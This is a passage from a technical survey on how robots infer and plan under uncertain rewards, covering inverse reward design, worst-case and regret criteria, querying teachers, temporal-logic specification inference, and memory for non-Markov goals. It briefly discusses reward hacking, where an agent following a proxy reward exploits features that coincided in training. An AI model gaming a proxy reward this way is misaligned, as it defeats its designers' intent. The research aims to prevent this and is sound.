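Here w·φ(v) is the true reward that the robot earns when it follows the proxy. The number β measures how good the designer is at her job, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ(v′)) over every proxy v′ she could have written. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief after reading the proxy is

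P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

where P(w) is its prior belief.

Suppose β is 1 and the designer can write one of two proxies, which send the robot along a dirt route or a grass route. If the dirt route is truly worth 3 and the grass route 1, she writes the dirt proxy with probability e³/(e³ + e), or 0.88. If the values are swapped, the probability is 0.12. A robot that starts with even odds and reads the dirt proxy therefore assigns probability 0.88 to her preferring dirt.

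The result for lava is different because the training map has no lava, so the lava total in φ(v) is 0 for every proxy. The true lava weight is multiplied by 0 in the numerator and throughout Z(w), and it drops out of the calculation. The robot's beliefs about lava therefore stay the same, even though the proxy gives lava a weight of 0.

The same reasoning applies to some cases of reward hacking. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading of the target in training. Then only the sum of their weights affects behaviour, so the robot can't tell which sensor the designer would trust if the readings differed.

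Z(w) is slow to compute because the robot has to solve a planning problem for each proxy the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sometimes use a random sample of proxies instead. Alternatively, the robot works out how it would behave in training under the proxy it was given, treats this behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

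They tested both versions on grid maps called Lavaland and measured how often the robot entered lava. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and lava covered 5 percent of the test maps. When the features indicated the terrain type directly, the robot reliably avoided the lava and was less easily fooled by cells that looked like the target to only one sensor. A robot that took the proxy literally did much worse.

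In a harder version, the robot received only 50 noisy numbers for each cell and had no lava indicator. The new method still avoided lava when the designer's reward was a linear function of these numbers. All the methods struggled when the reward depended on a classifier whose only labels were dirt, grass and target, because the classifier could easily label lava as a target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took the formal problem of reward design from Singh, Lewis and Barto. In the original problem, the designer knows the true goal, but her agent has limited abilities and may do better with a different reward. Inverse reward design instead assumes that the designer has limited abilities.

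### Averaging removes the uncertainty

The belief about lava wouldn't have helped if the robot had maximised its expected reward. Suppose a robot must carry coffee past a laptop, and it assigns probability 0.8 to a reward in which the laptop doesn't matter and 0.2 to one in which it matters a lot.

| Action | Laptop doesn't matter | Laptop matters | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
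| Over the laptop | 10 | −10 | 6.0 | −10 | 18 |
| Close beside it | 6 | 2 | 5.2 | 2 | 6 |
| Wide detour | 1 | 8 | 2.4 | 1 | 9 |

A robot that maximises expected reward carries the coffee over the laptop, just as it would if it were certain that the three actions were worth 6.0, 5.2 and 2.4.

This holds for whole policies too. If candidate Rᵢ has probability pᵢ, the expected return of a policy is

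Σ pᵢ E[Σ γᵗRᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗR̄(sₜ, aₜ)], where R̄ = Σ pᵢRᵢ

The average R̄ depends only on the state and action, so it is also a Markov reward. If the candidate Markov rewards share a discount factor and the robot's belief over them stays fixed while it acts, the robot behaves as if R̄ were its only reward, however many candidates there are.

Averaging can still be a sensible way to choose that one reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies how a robot can carry a teacher's behaviour over to a new environment. Many existing methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli instead plan with the mean of a bounded set of fitting rewards, and derive a formula for that mean.

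However, the mean depends on the prior, and a prior that looks neutral can be biased. Lazzati and Metelli show that if all rewards between −1 and 1 are equally likely, some policies are more likely than others to be optimal before the teacher has demonstrated anything. They design priors that remove this bias.

The scale of each candidate also matters, but optimal behaviour doesn't reveal it. Doubling every number in the "laptop matters" column gives a candidate that fits the same demonstrations. But the averages become 4.0, 5.6 and 4.0, and the robot now passes close beside the laptop.

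### What caution changes

Uncertainty can change behaviour if the robot is risk-averse. In the table, a robot that maximises its worst-case reward passes close beside the laptop, because that action earns at least 2 under either candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a similar method, in which the robot samples weights from its belief and chooses the path with the best worst case.

A rule based on worst cases depends on where each candidate's zero lies, which is usually arbitrary. If we subtract 1 from the first column of rewards and 8 from the second, the wide detour is worth 0 in both, and the ranking of the actions under each candidate stays the same. But the worst cases are now −18, −6 and 0, so the cautious robot switches to the wide detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure rewards against a reference point. In their tests, the average behaviour from training worked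 best as that point, probably because the training and test maps were so similar.

Another solution is to choose the action whose largest regret across the candidates is smallest. An action's regret under a candidate is how far it falls short of the best action under that candidate, so adding a constant to a candidate's column does not change its regrets. This rule also selects passing close beside the laptop. Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier applied it to MDPs with imprecisely known rewards in 2009. Lazzati and Metelli object that such rules can be too conservative and are generally hard to compute.

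The robot must also decide whether to take the worst case at each step or over the whole path. Taking it at each step gives a single pessimistic Markov reward, so the robot again acts as if it were certain. Taking it over the whole path can produce a goal that no Markov reward expresses. Suppose action x is worth 2 under the first candidate reward and 0 under the second, and action y is worth 0 and 2. Over two steps, doing x twice or y twice has a worst case of 0, while doing each once has a worst case of 2. The robot should therefore use the second step to do whichever action it didn't do on the first, as in Alice's exclusive-or task.

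Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that planning for the worst case over a whole path takes them outside ordinary MDPs. They got more robust results by taking the worst case at each step. They suggest this is because a single sampled reward then needs to be pessimistic about only one kind of terrain at a time.

A more basic drawback of caution is that the robot avoids good surprises along with bad ones. It would steer around an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it steers around lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

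### Asking and looking

In the laptop example, asking raises the robot's expected reward from 6.0 to 9.6. If the robot learns which candidate is true before it moves, it goes over the laptop with probability 0.8 and earns 10, or takes the wide detour with probability 0.2 and earns 8. It should therefore ask if the answer is reliable and the penalty for asking is below 3.6. A robot that was certain of the average reward would not accept any penalty for asking.

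A designer can also give the robot more evidence of her intent at the start. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), she writes a separate reward for each environment, and the robot treats each of these rewards as an observation of the same true reward.

Different kinds of evidence can also clarify each other. Hwang and colleagues use a language model to interpret vague instructions using a demonstration. The model receives the instruction, the teacher's path and the shortest path between the same two points. If the teacher said "stay away" and curved around a laptop, the model can infer that she meant the laptop. It then marks which parts of the robot's state matter for the instruction. During training, a penalty discourages the learned reward from depending on the other parts.

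In simulation, a method that used language without these marks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. The penalty was also more robust to the language model's mistakes than deleting the supposedly irrelevant parts of the state. On a real robot arm, the gap between the best path under the learned reward and the true optimum was 45 percent smaller than with the older method.

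The results on vague instructions are less conclusive. The test covered six simple preferences, each about staying close to or away from one object. The language model's suggestions included the right reading 76.4 percent of the time, but it offered only 1.12 readings on average, so when it was wrong, it had usually suggested just one reading. Hwang and colleagues also trained on the most accurate of five rounds of suggestions, which probably inflates the result. Their method produces a single learned reward instead of a distribution over rewards, and they leave explicit estimates of uncertainty to future work.

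Merker and colleagues address the teacher who neglected the laptop. In their model, she produces a path τ with probability proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ is a feature of the path, θᵢ is how much she cares about it and βᵢ is how much attention she pays to it. If βᵢ is 0, θᵢ drops out, just as the lava weight did.

To find neglected features, the robot looks at how much each one varies between demonstrations. A teacher who attends to the cup's tilt will keep it nearly constant, while her distance from the laptop may vary widely. A language model first removes features that are probably irrelevant. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it.

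In simulation, these targeted requests generally recovered the true reward faster than requests about random features. Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm by hand under three conditions, in which the robot gave no guidance, showed what it had learned so far, or named the neglected feature. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by about 2 percent of the range of possible rewards, while the other two conditions made it slightly worse.

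This gain depended on the learning algorithm as well as the explanation. The algorithm assumed that people who had heard the explanation attended to the named feature and largely ignored the others. Without this assumption, the same demonstrations made the reward worse. With it applied in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. The explanations didn't reduce people's workload, and only five of the 12 participants preferred them. The participants knew that all four features mattered, and the robot always named the right one, so the study didn't test whether a robot can tell if a person neglected a feature or didn't care about it.

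In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot shows people two paths and asks which they prefer. It starts with what it learned from the demonstrations about the weights of well-covered features, assumes nothing about the weights of neglected ones, and puts the weights of irrelevant ones near zero. It then asks the question whose answer it expects to be most informative.

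In simulation, this starting belief improved results over a standard method by 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten, with a largest gain of 30.8 percent. In a study with 12 people, the starting belief and an explanation of what to focus on each helped, and using both helped more. The robot again had the correct list of neglected features. Participants reported far less physical effort than those in the earlier study, but their overall workload wasn't significantly lower.

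Narrow questions had a drawback in the simulations. When people had neglected only one feature in their demonstrations, asking them to focus on it helped at first, but performance declined as the questions continued. Someone who thinks only about the laptop can't tell the robot how much the laptop matters relative to spilling the coffee.

A robot can sometimes get the information it needs by inspecting its surroundings. Ravichandran and colleagues sent a robot to find a hazardous barrel, and it pulled tarps off two barrels and read the signs underneath. Over 15 tasks, its success rate was within 7 percentage points of an oracle's and more than four times that of a planner that couldn't revise its plan.

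### When no candidate is right

None of these questions helps if every candidate reward is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't expect their method to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. Their candidates all score one state at a time, as do those of Hwang and colleagues and Merker and colleagues, so they may not be able to express a goal about order or repetition.

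The method of choosing questions can keep the robot from detecting this problem. Merker and colleagues sum each feature over the states in a path. Two paths that visit the same states in a different order have the same totals, so every candidate reward scores them equally. The robot calculates that comparing them would provide no information, so it never asks for that comparison.

In the corridor, even the right questions don't help if the robot's state contains only its location. Suppose the robot asks the designer about the coffee errand, and she prefers it both to going straight to the office and to shuttling between S and C forever. No reward over locations fits both preferences, because the errand's return is always a weighted average of the other two returns.

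A robot that allows for human error will conclude that she is sometimes mistaken. If it asks both questions equally often and uses the standard model of noisy choices, one of the best-fitting rewards gives 2.2 for the office and 0 for the coffee machine. All the best-fitting rewards favour going straight to the office. More answers of the same kind make the robot more confident of this.

The designer could prevent this by adding the right facts about the past to the state, but she has to choose them before the robot starts learning, when she may not know which ones will matter. The alternative is to let the candidates describe histories, for example by giving the robot a belief over LTL formulas.

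## The case for planning with a belief over temporal logic formulas

A robot may not know which rules its teacher has in mind, and some of the possible rules may concern the order of events. Planning with uncertain specifications (PUnS) addresses both problems. The robot has a probability distribution over LTL formulas and chooses actions by scoring whole histories against it. Ankit Shah, who developed the method with Shen Li and Julie Shah, describes the robot in Robohub's *Showing robots how to do your chores* as "essentially hedging its bets".

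### Learning a belief from demonstrations

PUnS takes the belief as given. In the main experiment it comes from an earlier method, Bayesian specification inference, which Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, introduced. The set of all LTL formulas is far too large to search, so their robot considers only formulas that join three kinds of clause with "and":

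- Always: □τ. The condition τ must hold at every step. For example, the robot must keep away from the centrepiece of a table.
- Eventually: π → ◇ω. If π holds at the start, the robot must at some point complete the subtask ω. For example, if the meal includes soup, it must put out a bowl.
- Order: π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁). If the first subtask is required, the second must wait until the first is complete.

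The designer supplies the list of possible conditions and subtasks, along with the labelling function that detects them, so the robot only has to infer which clauses belong in the formula.

It starts from a prior that includes each possible "always" and "eventually" clause with probability 0.8. For the order clauses, Shah and colleagues try three priors. The first puts all the subtasks in a single random sequence. The second splits the sequence into separate chains, starting a new chain after each subtask with probability 0.3. The third arranges the subtasks in trees, where each subtask must come before everything below it.

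The robot then weighs each formula φ by how well it explains the demonstrations. If φ has N clauses, the likelihood of a demonstration is

P(demonstration | φ) ∝ 2ᴺ if the demonstration satisfies φ, and a small number ε if it doesn't

A demonstration could satisfy each clause by luck, as if by a coin toss. Satisfying ten clauses by luck is less likely than satisfying two, so the robot treats it as stronger evidence that the teacher meant all ten. This is a version of the size principle from Joshua Tenenbaum's work on concept learning, which favours the most restrictive hypothesis that fits the data. Shah and colleagues choose ε so that one demonstration that breaks a formula cancels the support of four that satisfy it.

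Suppose two formulas differ only in that one requires the dishes to be placed before the cutlery. Each demonstration with the dishes first doubles the odds of the stricter formula, so a robot that starts with even odds reaches 1,024 to 1 after ten demonstrations. The likelihood does not account for a teacher who places the dishes first out of habit.

Shah and colleagues also tested a likelihood that drops the size principle and ignores the number of clauses. On a task where an agent had to visit four points in a fixed order, the robot then favoured simple formulas that fitted every demonstration but left out much of the task.

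The robot approximates its belief by sampling 10,000 formulas. At each step, it proposes a new formula and moves to it with probability min(1, P(new | data) / P(current | data)). It then sets each formula's probability to its share of the samples.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on 71 demonstrations of setting a table with up to eight pieces. The dinner plate, small plate and bowl formed a stack, so they had to go down in that order. With the prior based on chains, the correct formula was always among the five most probable. With the prior based on trees, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations had an extra rule that the fork must go down before the spoon, which people had done in all but four demonstrations.

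An extension of the method made the same kind of mistake on a very different task. In *Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2023) used 24 simulated air-combat exercises, which an expert had marked as achieving or failing each of three objectives. Trained only on successes, the method detected between 63 and 100 percent of the failures, depending on the objective, while a neural network trained on the same successes detected none. But for the objective of losing no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft, the inferred formula also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons, which wasn't part of the objective but usually happened when the objective was met.

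### Four ways to satisfy a belief

A history either satisfies a formula or doesn't, but it's less clear what it means to satisfy a probability distribution over formulas. Shah and colleagues propose four criteria. Let s(φ) be 1 if the history satisfies φ and −1 if it doesn't.

| Criterion | Score of a history | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | s(φ\*), where φ\* is the most probable formula | One formula dominates and computing power is scarce |
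| Maximum coverage | Σ s(φ) over all candidates | Each formula comes from a different expert |
| Minimum regret | Σ P(φ) s(φ) over all candidates | The robot inferred the formulas from demonstrations |
| Chance constrained | Σ P(φ) s(φ) over the most probable candidates only | There are a few likely formulas and many unlikely ones |

Under the chance-constrained criterion, the designer chooses an acceptable probability of failure, δ. The robot selects formulas from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ, and ignores the rest.

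Despite its name, minimum regret is an average, unrelated to the worst-case regret rule for the coffee and the laptop. If a history has probability p of satisfying the intended formula, its score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The robot therefore maximises the chance that its teacher would accept what it does. Averaging over a fixed belief always gives a single reward function, and the robot acts as if it were certain of it. The robot still hedges, because one history can often satisfy several formulas.

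Using formulas also avoids the problem that demonstrations don't reveal the scale of a reward, because satisfying any formula scores 1 and violating it scores −1. But this scale is a convention, and it ignores how serious a violation is. Knocking over the centrepiece counts the same as putting the fork down too early, and a history that breaks one clause of a formula scores no better than one that breaks them all.

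### From a belief to one automaton

To plan with a belief, the robot has to keep track of every candidate formula at once. Shah and colleagues work through an example with two formulas, which they later restated in terms of tableware:

- φ₁ = □¬fork ∧ ◇bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate), with probability 0.3
- φ₂ = □¬fork ∧ ◇bowl, with probability 0.7

Both formulas forbid the fork and require the bowl. φ₁ also requires the robot to put down the plate before the bowl.

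Progression rewrites each formula after every step. φ₁ can take four forms: the original, □¬fork ∧ ◇bowl after the plate, □¬fork after the bowl has followed, and "false". φ₂ can take three: the original, □¬fork and "false". Pairing every form of φ₁ with every form of φ₂ gives 12 states, but most of these pairs can't occur. For example, no history satisfies φ₁ and breaks φ₂. The algorithm therefore begins with the original pair and adds only the pairs that some step can lead to, which leaves five:

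| What has happened | φ₁ has become | φ₂ has become | Reward for minimum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | φ₁ | φ₂ | 0 |
| Plate | □¬fork ∧ ◇bowl | □¬fork ∧ ◇bowl | 0 |
| Plate, then bowl | □¬fork | □¬fork | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 |
| Bowl without plate | false | □¬fork | −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4 |
| Fork | false | false | −0.3 − 0.7 = −1.0 |

The last three states end the episode. The algorithm counts □¬fork as a success, even though the robot could have put down the fork if the episode had continued. Without this rule, a permanent ban can keep an agent from ever earning its reward. The rule works for formulas that consist of a safe part and a co-safe part, the only kind PUnS accepts.

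The five states and their rewards form a reward machine. Combining this machine with the environment gives an ordinary MDP, so the robot can use standard learning algorithms, including ones with counterfactual updates.

In the example, the robot's best course is to put down the plate first, even though this is probably unnecessary under its belief. If φ₁ has probability p and there is no discounting, starting with the bowl has an expected reward of 1 − 2p, while starting with the plate has an expected reward of 1, so the plate is the better start for any p above 0. With a discount factor of 0.95 and one step per piece, the extra step for the plate is still worthwhile whenever p is above 0.025.

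### Where the criteria disagree

The criteria give the same result when the strictest formula is also the most probable. To show how they can differ, Shah and colleagues use a small environment where the agent starts in the centre and can move to four corners, called T₀, W₀, W₁ and W₂. Every formula forbids T₀.

In one case, the agent must visit one of the corners W₀, W₁ and W₂ but doesn't know which, and their probabilities are 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35. Under the most-likely criterion, the agent always visits W₀ and visits the other two only by chance. Under maximum coverage and minimum regret, it visits all three, in any order. With δ at 0.3, the chance-constrained agent keeps the formulas for W₀ and W₂, whose probabilities add up to 0.75, and always visits both.

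In another case, no history satisfies all three formulas. Two of them, with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15, forbid W₂. The first also requires W₀, and the second also requires W₁. The third formula requires W₂ and has probability 0.8.

| Criterion | Visit W₀ and W₁ | Visit W₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum coverage | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 |
| Minimum regret | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

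Maximum coverage selects behaviour that is probably wrong. Maximum coverage makes sense if the formulas are the wishes of three people with an equal say, but not much sense if the robot inferred the formulas itself, because a reading of the task then counts for more simply by appearing in more versions.

Minimum regret can favor doing nothing when experts firmly disagree. If the robot gives equal weight to two culinary experts who insist on opposite orders for setting the table, either order scores 0. With three equally weighted experts and three incompatible orders, each order scores 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. But the compiled reward stays at 0 until every formula has been satisfied or broken, so a robot that is free to wait does best by never setting the table. Waiting is also optimal whenever no history has a better than even chance of being right.

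### Setting the table

For their main experiment, Shah and colleagues used the table with eight pieces and a belief the robot had formed from 30 demonstrations. They chose this belief because it was the most uncertain available. It contained 25 formulas, and the correct one was only the fourth most probable. The formulas' average similarity to the correct one was 85 percent, where similarity is the number of clauses two formulas share divided by the number that appear in either.

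The environment's state recorded which of the eight pieces were in place, which gives 2⁸ = 256 states. At each step the robot chose a piece to place and succeeded 80 percent of the time. Under minimum regret, the automaton for the belief had 3,025 states, so the combined MDP had 256 × 3,025 = 774,400 states. Counterfactual updates made learning faster and more consistent.

They then compared four versions of the robot, running each 20,000 times in simulation and 20 times on a real robot arm.

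| Criterion | Formulas | Automaton states | Simulated runs that broke a rule | Different orders in simulation | Robot runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 | 0 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 | 0 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 | 0 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 | 8 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the true order rules. A robot that followed only this formula failed about half the time, as you'd expect if it left the order of two stacked pieces to chance. It used 10,215 different orders for the eight pieces, but only 6,720 orders are correct, so at least 3,495 of those it used were wrong.

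Shah and colleagues describe the results as a trade-off between risk, variety and computation. Minimum regret is the least risky, but it needs the largest automaton and uses the fewest orders. Variety is useful because a robot with many acceptable orders to choose from can adapt when something gets in its way. For example, when an object was hidden from view, the robot placed the others first, then waited for it to reappear.

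The first few formulas prevented most of the failures. Going from one formula to three cut failures from 10,080 to 13. Going from four formulas to 25 prevented only two more failures in 20,000 runs, while making the automaton almost seven times as large and cutting the number of different orders by more than half. For this belief, the chance-constrained criterion looks like the better choice unless mistakes are very harmful. The real robot runs don't help in choosing among the three safer versions, since none broke a rule and each used 20 different orders in 20 runs.

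### What the memory is for

PUnS is meant for tasks that depend on history, but the table-setting task hardly needs memory. The robot's state lists the pieces in place and the robot never removes one, so a Markov penalty for placing a piece too early is enough to enforce the order. On a poster for the 2018 paper, Shah and colleagues call the task "Not Markovian in object poses". That is true if the task is judged only by the finished table, which looks the same whatever order the pieces were placed in, but a reward can also depend on the individual steps.

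The 3,025 automaton states instead record which of the 25 formulas the robot has already broken and what remains of the others. The robot can need this record because breaking a formula twice is no worse than breaking it once. Suppose a candidate formula contains two rules, one about the bowl and one about the knife. After the robot breaks the bowl rule, it has no reason to follow the knife rule unless another candidate includes it. So the robot's best action can depend on which formulas it has broken as well as which pieces are in place. A robot that never breaks a rule doesn't need to record broken formulas.

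A designer could avoid most of this memory by penalising each broken order rule in proportion to the probability that the rule belongs to the intended formula, which gives a Markov reward over the original 256 states. The robot would then minimise the expected number of broken rules instead of maximising the chance of breaking none. If all the candidate rules are compatible, both approaches favour histories that break no rule. Shah and colleagues didn't compare PUnS with such a reward, so their experiment is good evidence for hedging across several readings but weak evidence that the readings had to be formulas over histories.

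The four-corners environment is a better test of history-dependence. Its state gives only the agent's location, so the agent needs memory to know which corners it has visited. The table task would require memory too if the robot could clear pieces away. A bowl without a small plate would then be a mistake if the plate had never been there, but not if the robot had put the plate down first and later removed it.

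### Limits of the method

In the worst case, the automaton grows exponentially with the number of formulas. If each of the 25 formulas needed 193 states, as the most probable one did, there would be about 10⁵⁷ combinations. The actual automaton had only 3,025 states because the candidates shared most of their clauses. A belief spread over unrelated formulas wouldn't have this advantage.

The belief also covers a finite set of formulas, which normally has to include the correct one. The table-setting results suggest a slightly weaker requirement, that the formulas together contain all the true rules. With δ at 0.3, the robot kept only the three most probable formulas and dropped the correct one, which ranked fourth. It still broke a rule in only 13 of 20,000 runs, presumably because the three remaining formulas met this weaker requirement. Extra rules somewhat restrict what the robot can do,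 but it has no incentive to follow a rule that is missing from every formula.

Some tasks don't fit the templates. For example, "always move in the same direction" requires joining four clauses with "or", but the templates allow only "and". Spreading the belief over the four directions isn't equivalent. If each direction has probability 0.25, each scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, although the designer would be happy with any of them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the templates limit what their inference method can express. They also note that it relies on the designer to supply the propositions, and PUnS likewise assumes a known labelling function.

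Finally, a PUnS robot never asks its teacher anything, and its belief doesn't change while it acts. Under minimum regret, it often has no reason to ask. In the example with the plate and the bowl, the robot can already score 1.0 by satisfying both formulas, so learning which one is correct wouldn't raise its score. The criterion doesn't count the freedom the robot would gain from knowing that a rule is unnecessary. Asking raises the expected score only when the formulas conflict. In the second case with the four corners, a reliable answer would raise it from 0.6 to 1.0.

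### Asking the teacher to judge

*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) makes a similar criticism of PUnS, that a robot trying to satisfy many candidate formulas may follow rules nobody intended. In the paper's method, the robot performs the task in a way it is unsure about, and the teacher then says whether the result is acceptable.

The robot can use its existing automaton to choose what to perform. If a history ends with a minimum-regret reward of R, its probability of being acceptable under the robot's belief is (1 + R)/2. In the earlier example, the three endings have probabilities of 1, 0.7 and 0. The most informative ending is the one with a probability closest to 0.5, here 0.7, so the robot should put down the bowl without the plate. To plan this, it replaces the rewards with 1 for the chosen ending, 0 for the states on the way to it and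 −1 for all others. φ₁ becomes very improbable if the teacher accepts the result, and φ₂ does if she rejects it.

In simulation, the robot received two correct demonstrations of a task with up to five points to visit and five threats, then asked for between one and six judgements. Shah and colleagues compared it with a robot that performed random actions for the teacher to judge, and with one that received further demonstrations instead. They ran 200 trials for each number of questions. The robot that chose its own questions ended with the belief most similar to the correct formula, and its advantage grew with the number of questions. The robot that only watched demonstrations became about equally confident but was more often wrong. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated identical demonstrations had made it confident in rules that didn't exist, as one would expect from the size principle.

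They also tested the method with people, using a real robot and five pieces of tableware. Each person gave two demonstrations and judged three performances, and the robot then set the table three more times. The results cover 27 people, 15 in person and 12 by video link.

Twenty-one of them taught a task that required placing all five pieces, with the two plates and the bowl in order. The most probable formula was exactly right for 14 of these. The other six taught a task where the fork and knife were optional and the small plate was forbidden. The formula was exactly right for two of the six. The robot still set the table correctly in every test.

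A robot that follows a few unnecessary rules still sets the table correctly, so the perfect test record doesn't show that it learned the right rules. The formulas are a better measure of what it learned, and on the task with optional pieces the learned formula was usually at least slightly wrong. Everyone in the study used the same method, so only the simulations show that choosing questions carefully helps. The model also assumes that the teacher's judgements are always right.

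### Later work

In *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks*, a thesis that brings these methods together, Shah (2021) lets the robot choose whether to request another demonstration or a judgement of its own performance. This choice allowed the robot to learn the correct task even from teachers who didn't pick their demonstrations to be informative.

Sobti, Shome and Kavraki (2023) changed the surroundings instead of asking questions. In *Efficient Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Human Demonstrations using Experiment Design*, they collected 600 demonstrations from 20 people, who moved a simulated robot around a screen to visit coloured regions. When the layout stayed the same, people tended to repeat themselves, and the 2018 method inferred order rules that weren't part of the task. Ten demonstrations weren't enough to correct this for a task with no order rules.

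The solution is to find the order rules the robot believes most strongly and arrange the regions so that following those rules requires a detour. For example, if the robot suspects that red must come before blue, it puts blue on the way to red. A person with no rule in mind will probably visit blue first, so passing blue to reach red is strong evidence of a rule. With these layouts, the inferred formula was close to the correct one within ten demonstrations on all four tasks. The method depends on people taking short routes, and the study tested it only on a flat screen.

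Other researchers have extended the idea beyond LTL templates. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) infers a reward machine from an expert's behaviour, so the rewards can take more than two values. According to *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026), that method does not guarantee that the expert's behaviour is enough to identify the right machine. The same paper mentions a 2026 system by Zhu and colleagues that learns reward machines from uncertain labels and keeps a distribution over the machine's current state. *Reinforcement Learning of Action and Query Policies with LTL Instructions* (2023) presents an agent that follows LTL instructions with unreliable event detectors and learns when to make queries as well as how to act.

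Some recent systems begin with written instructions instead of demonstrations. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) translates an instruction into one LTL formula and guarantees a chosen rate of correct translations. The guarantee holds only for the distribution of instructions and correct formulas that the designers used for calibration. If a new user means something different by the same ambiguous phrase, translations may be wrong more often than the guarantee allows.

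*ClarifySTL* (2026) describes candidate formulas in ordinary language and asks the user to choose between them before it commits to one. The formulas are in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for numerical measurements. Human annotators scored the best model's descriptions between 93.9 and 95.6 percent for accuracy. The system generally asks only when it finds a specific ambiguous phrase in the requirement, so it would probably not ask about a rule the user forgot to mention.

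## What added memory can and cannot repair, and what it costs

Suppose a designer gives every possible history h a score f(h) and wants the agent to maximise the expected score. If the task has limited length, storing enough of the history in the state makes the reward Markov, so the choice between history-based and Markov rewards is only a practical one. Some goals can't be written as an expected score over histories, and a reward can't express them however much memory is added.

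| Goal | What the state must record |
|---|---|
| Coffee, then the office | Whether the agent has coffee |
| Always move in the same direction | The first direction |
| Use each action in exactly one state | The first action |
| Highest expected square root of the return | A running total of rewards |
| Several objectives with different discount factors | One weight per objective |
| High return with low variance | A running total, which gives the best policy but not the full ranking |
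| Highest minimum of several expected returns | Nothing is enough |
| Highest expected return within a limit on another | Nothing is enough |
| Always be able to get back to the start | Nothing is enough if the environment is unknown |

### A few facts about the past

Tasks about the order of events usually need only a little memory, and Bacchus and colleagues showed that an algorithm can add it. The "exclusive or" task, in which Bob has two actions and Alice wants him to take a different one in each of two states, is also easy to repair. According to Bowling and colleagues, *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolved it with a simple way of constructing states.

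One solution is to record Bob's action on his first visit to s₀. If he took a₁, he should keep taking it in s₀ and take a₂ in s₁. If he took a₂, he should keep taking it in s₀ and take a₁ in s₁. Each departure from this pattern earns −1, and every other action earns 0. The two acceptable policies have a return of 0, while the other two lose 1 on every visit to s₁. The enlarged environment has five states: s₀ before Bob has acted, and s₀ and s₁ with each of the two possible records.

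Bob doesn't need this memory to behave well, since each acceptable policy depends only on the current state. If he tried all four stationary policies and compared their returns, he would find a good one without seeing the record. But if he uses Q-learning, he should see it, because otherwise the same action in s₁ sometimes earns 0 and sometimes −1 for no reason he can detect.

### Running totals

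A designer who wants the agent to be careful with risk might ask it to maximise the expected square root of its total reward. The best choice can then depend on what the agent has already earned. Suppose it must choose between a certain 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing, without discounting:

| Earned so far | Expected square root with the certain 5 | Expected square root with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
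| 0 | 2.24 | 1.66 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 5.02 |

The agent should take the 5 when its running total is low and gamble when it is high. If the state includes the running total, the designer can set each step's reward to the resulting increase in the square root of the total, and the ordinary theory applies again.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, develop this idea for discounted rewards. They call the running total the agent's stock and update it by

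cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ) / γ

If Gₜ is the discounted return from step t onwards, it follows that

c₀ + G₀ = γᵗ(cₜ + Gₜ)

At any time t, the final total is γᵗ times the sum of the current stock and the return still to come. Dividing the stock by γ at every step keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 received a hundred steps ago adds about 37,600 to the stock, because rewards are now discounted so heavily that the agent can do little to change the total.

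The factor γᵗ is harmless if rescaling all the totals doesn't change which gamble the designer prefers. This holds for a square-root utility function, which turns γᵗ into a constant factor. With an exponential utility function, the agent's caution depends on the size of the stakes, so the state must also record the time.

The designer can also choose the initial stock c₀, which makes the method more flexible. Suppose she cares about the average of the worst tenth of returns. This average equals

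max over b of { b + 10 E[min(G − b, 0)] }

For a fixed b, the agent only has to minimize its expected shortfall below b. It can do this by starting with a stock of −b and tracking the total. The designer then looks for the best b. Ávila Pires and colleagues credit Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott with introducing this use of stock in 2011.

They also built a deep learning agent that observes its stock, and tested it on small grids and the Atari game Pong. In Pong, a single trained agent could reach different specific scores within a range, depending on its initial stock, whereas an ordinary agent only learns to score as high as it can.

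Combining objectives with different discount factors takes less memory than this. If the discount factors are constant, the changing weights in Pitis's solution depend only on how many steps have passed, so the agent only needs to keep a step count.

### Penalising variance

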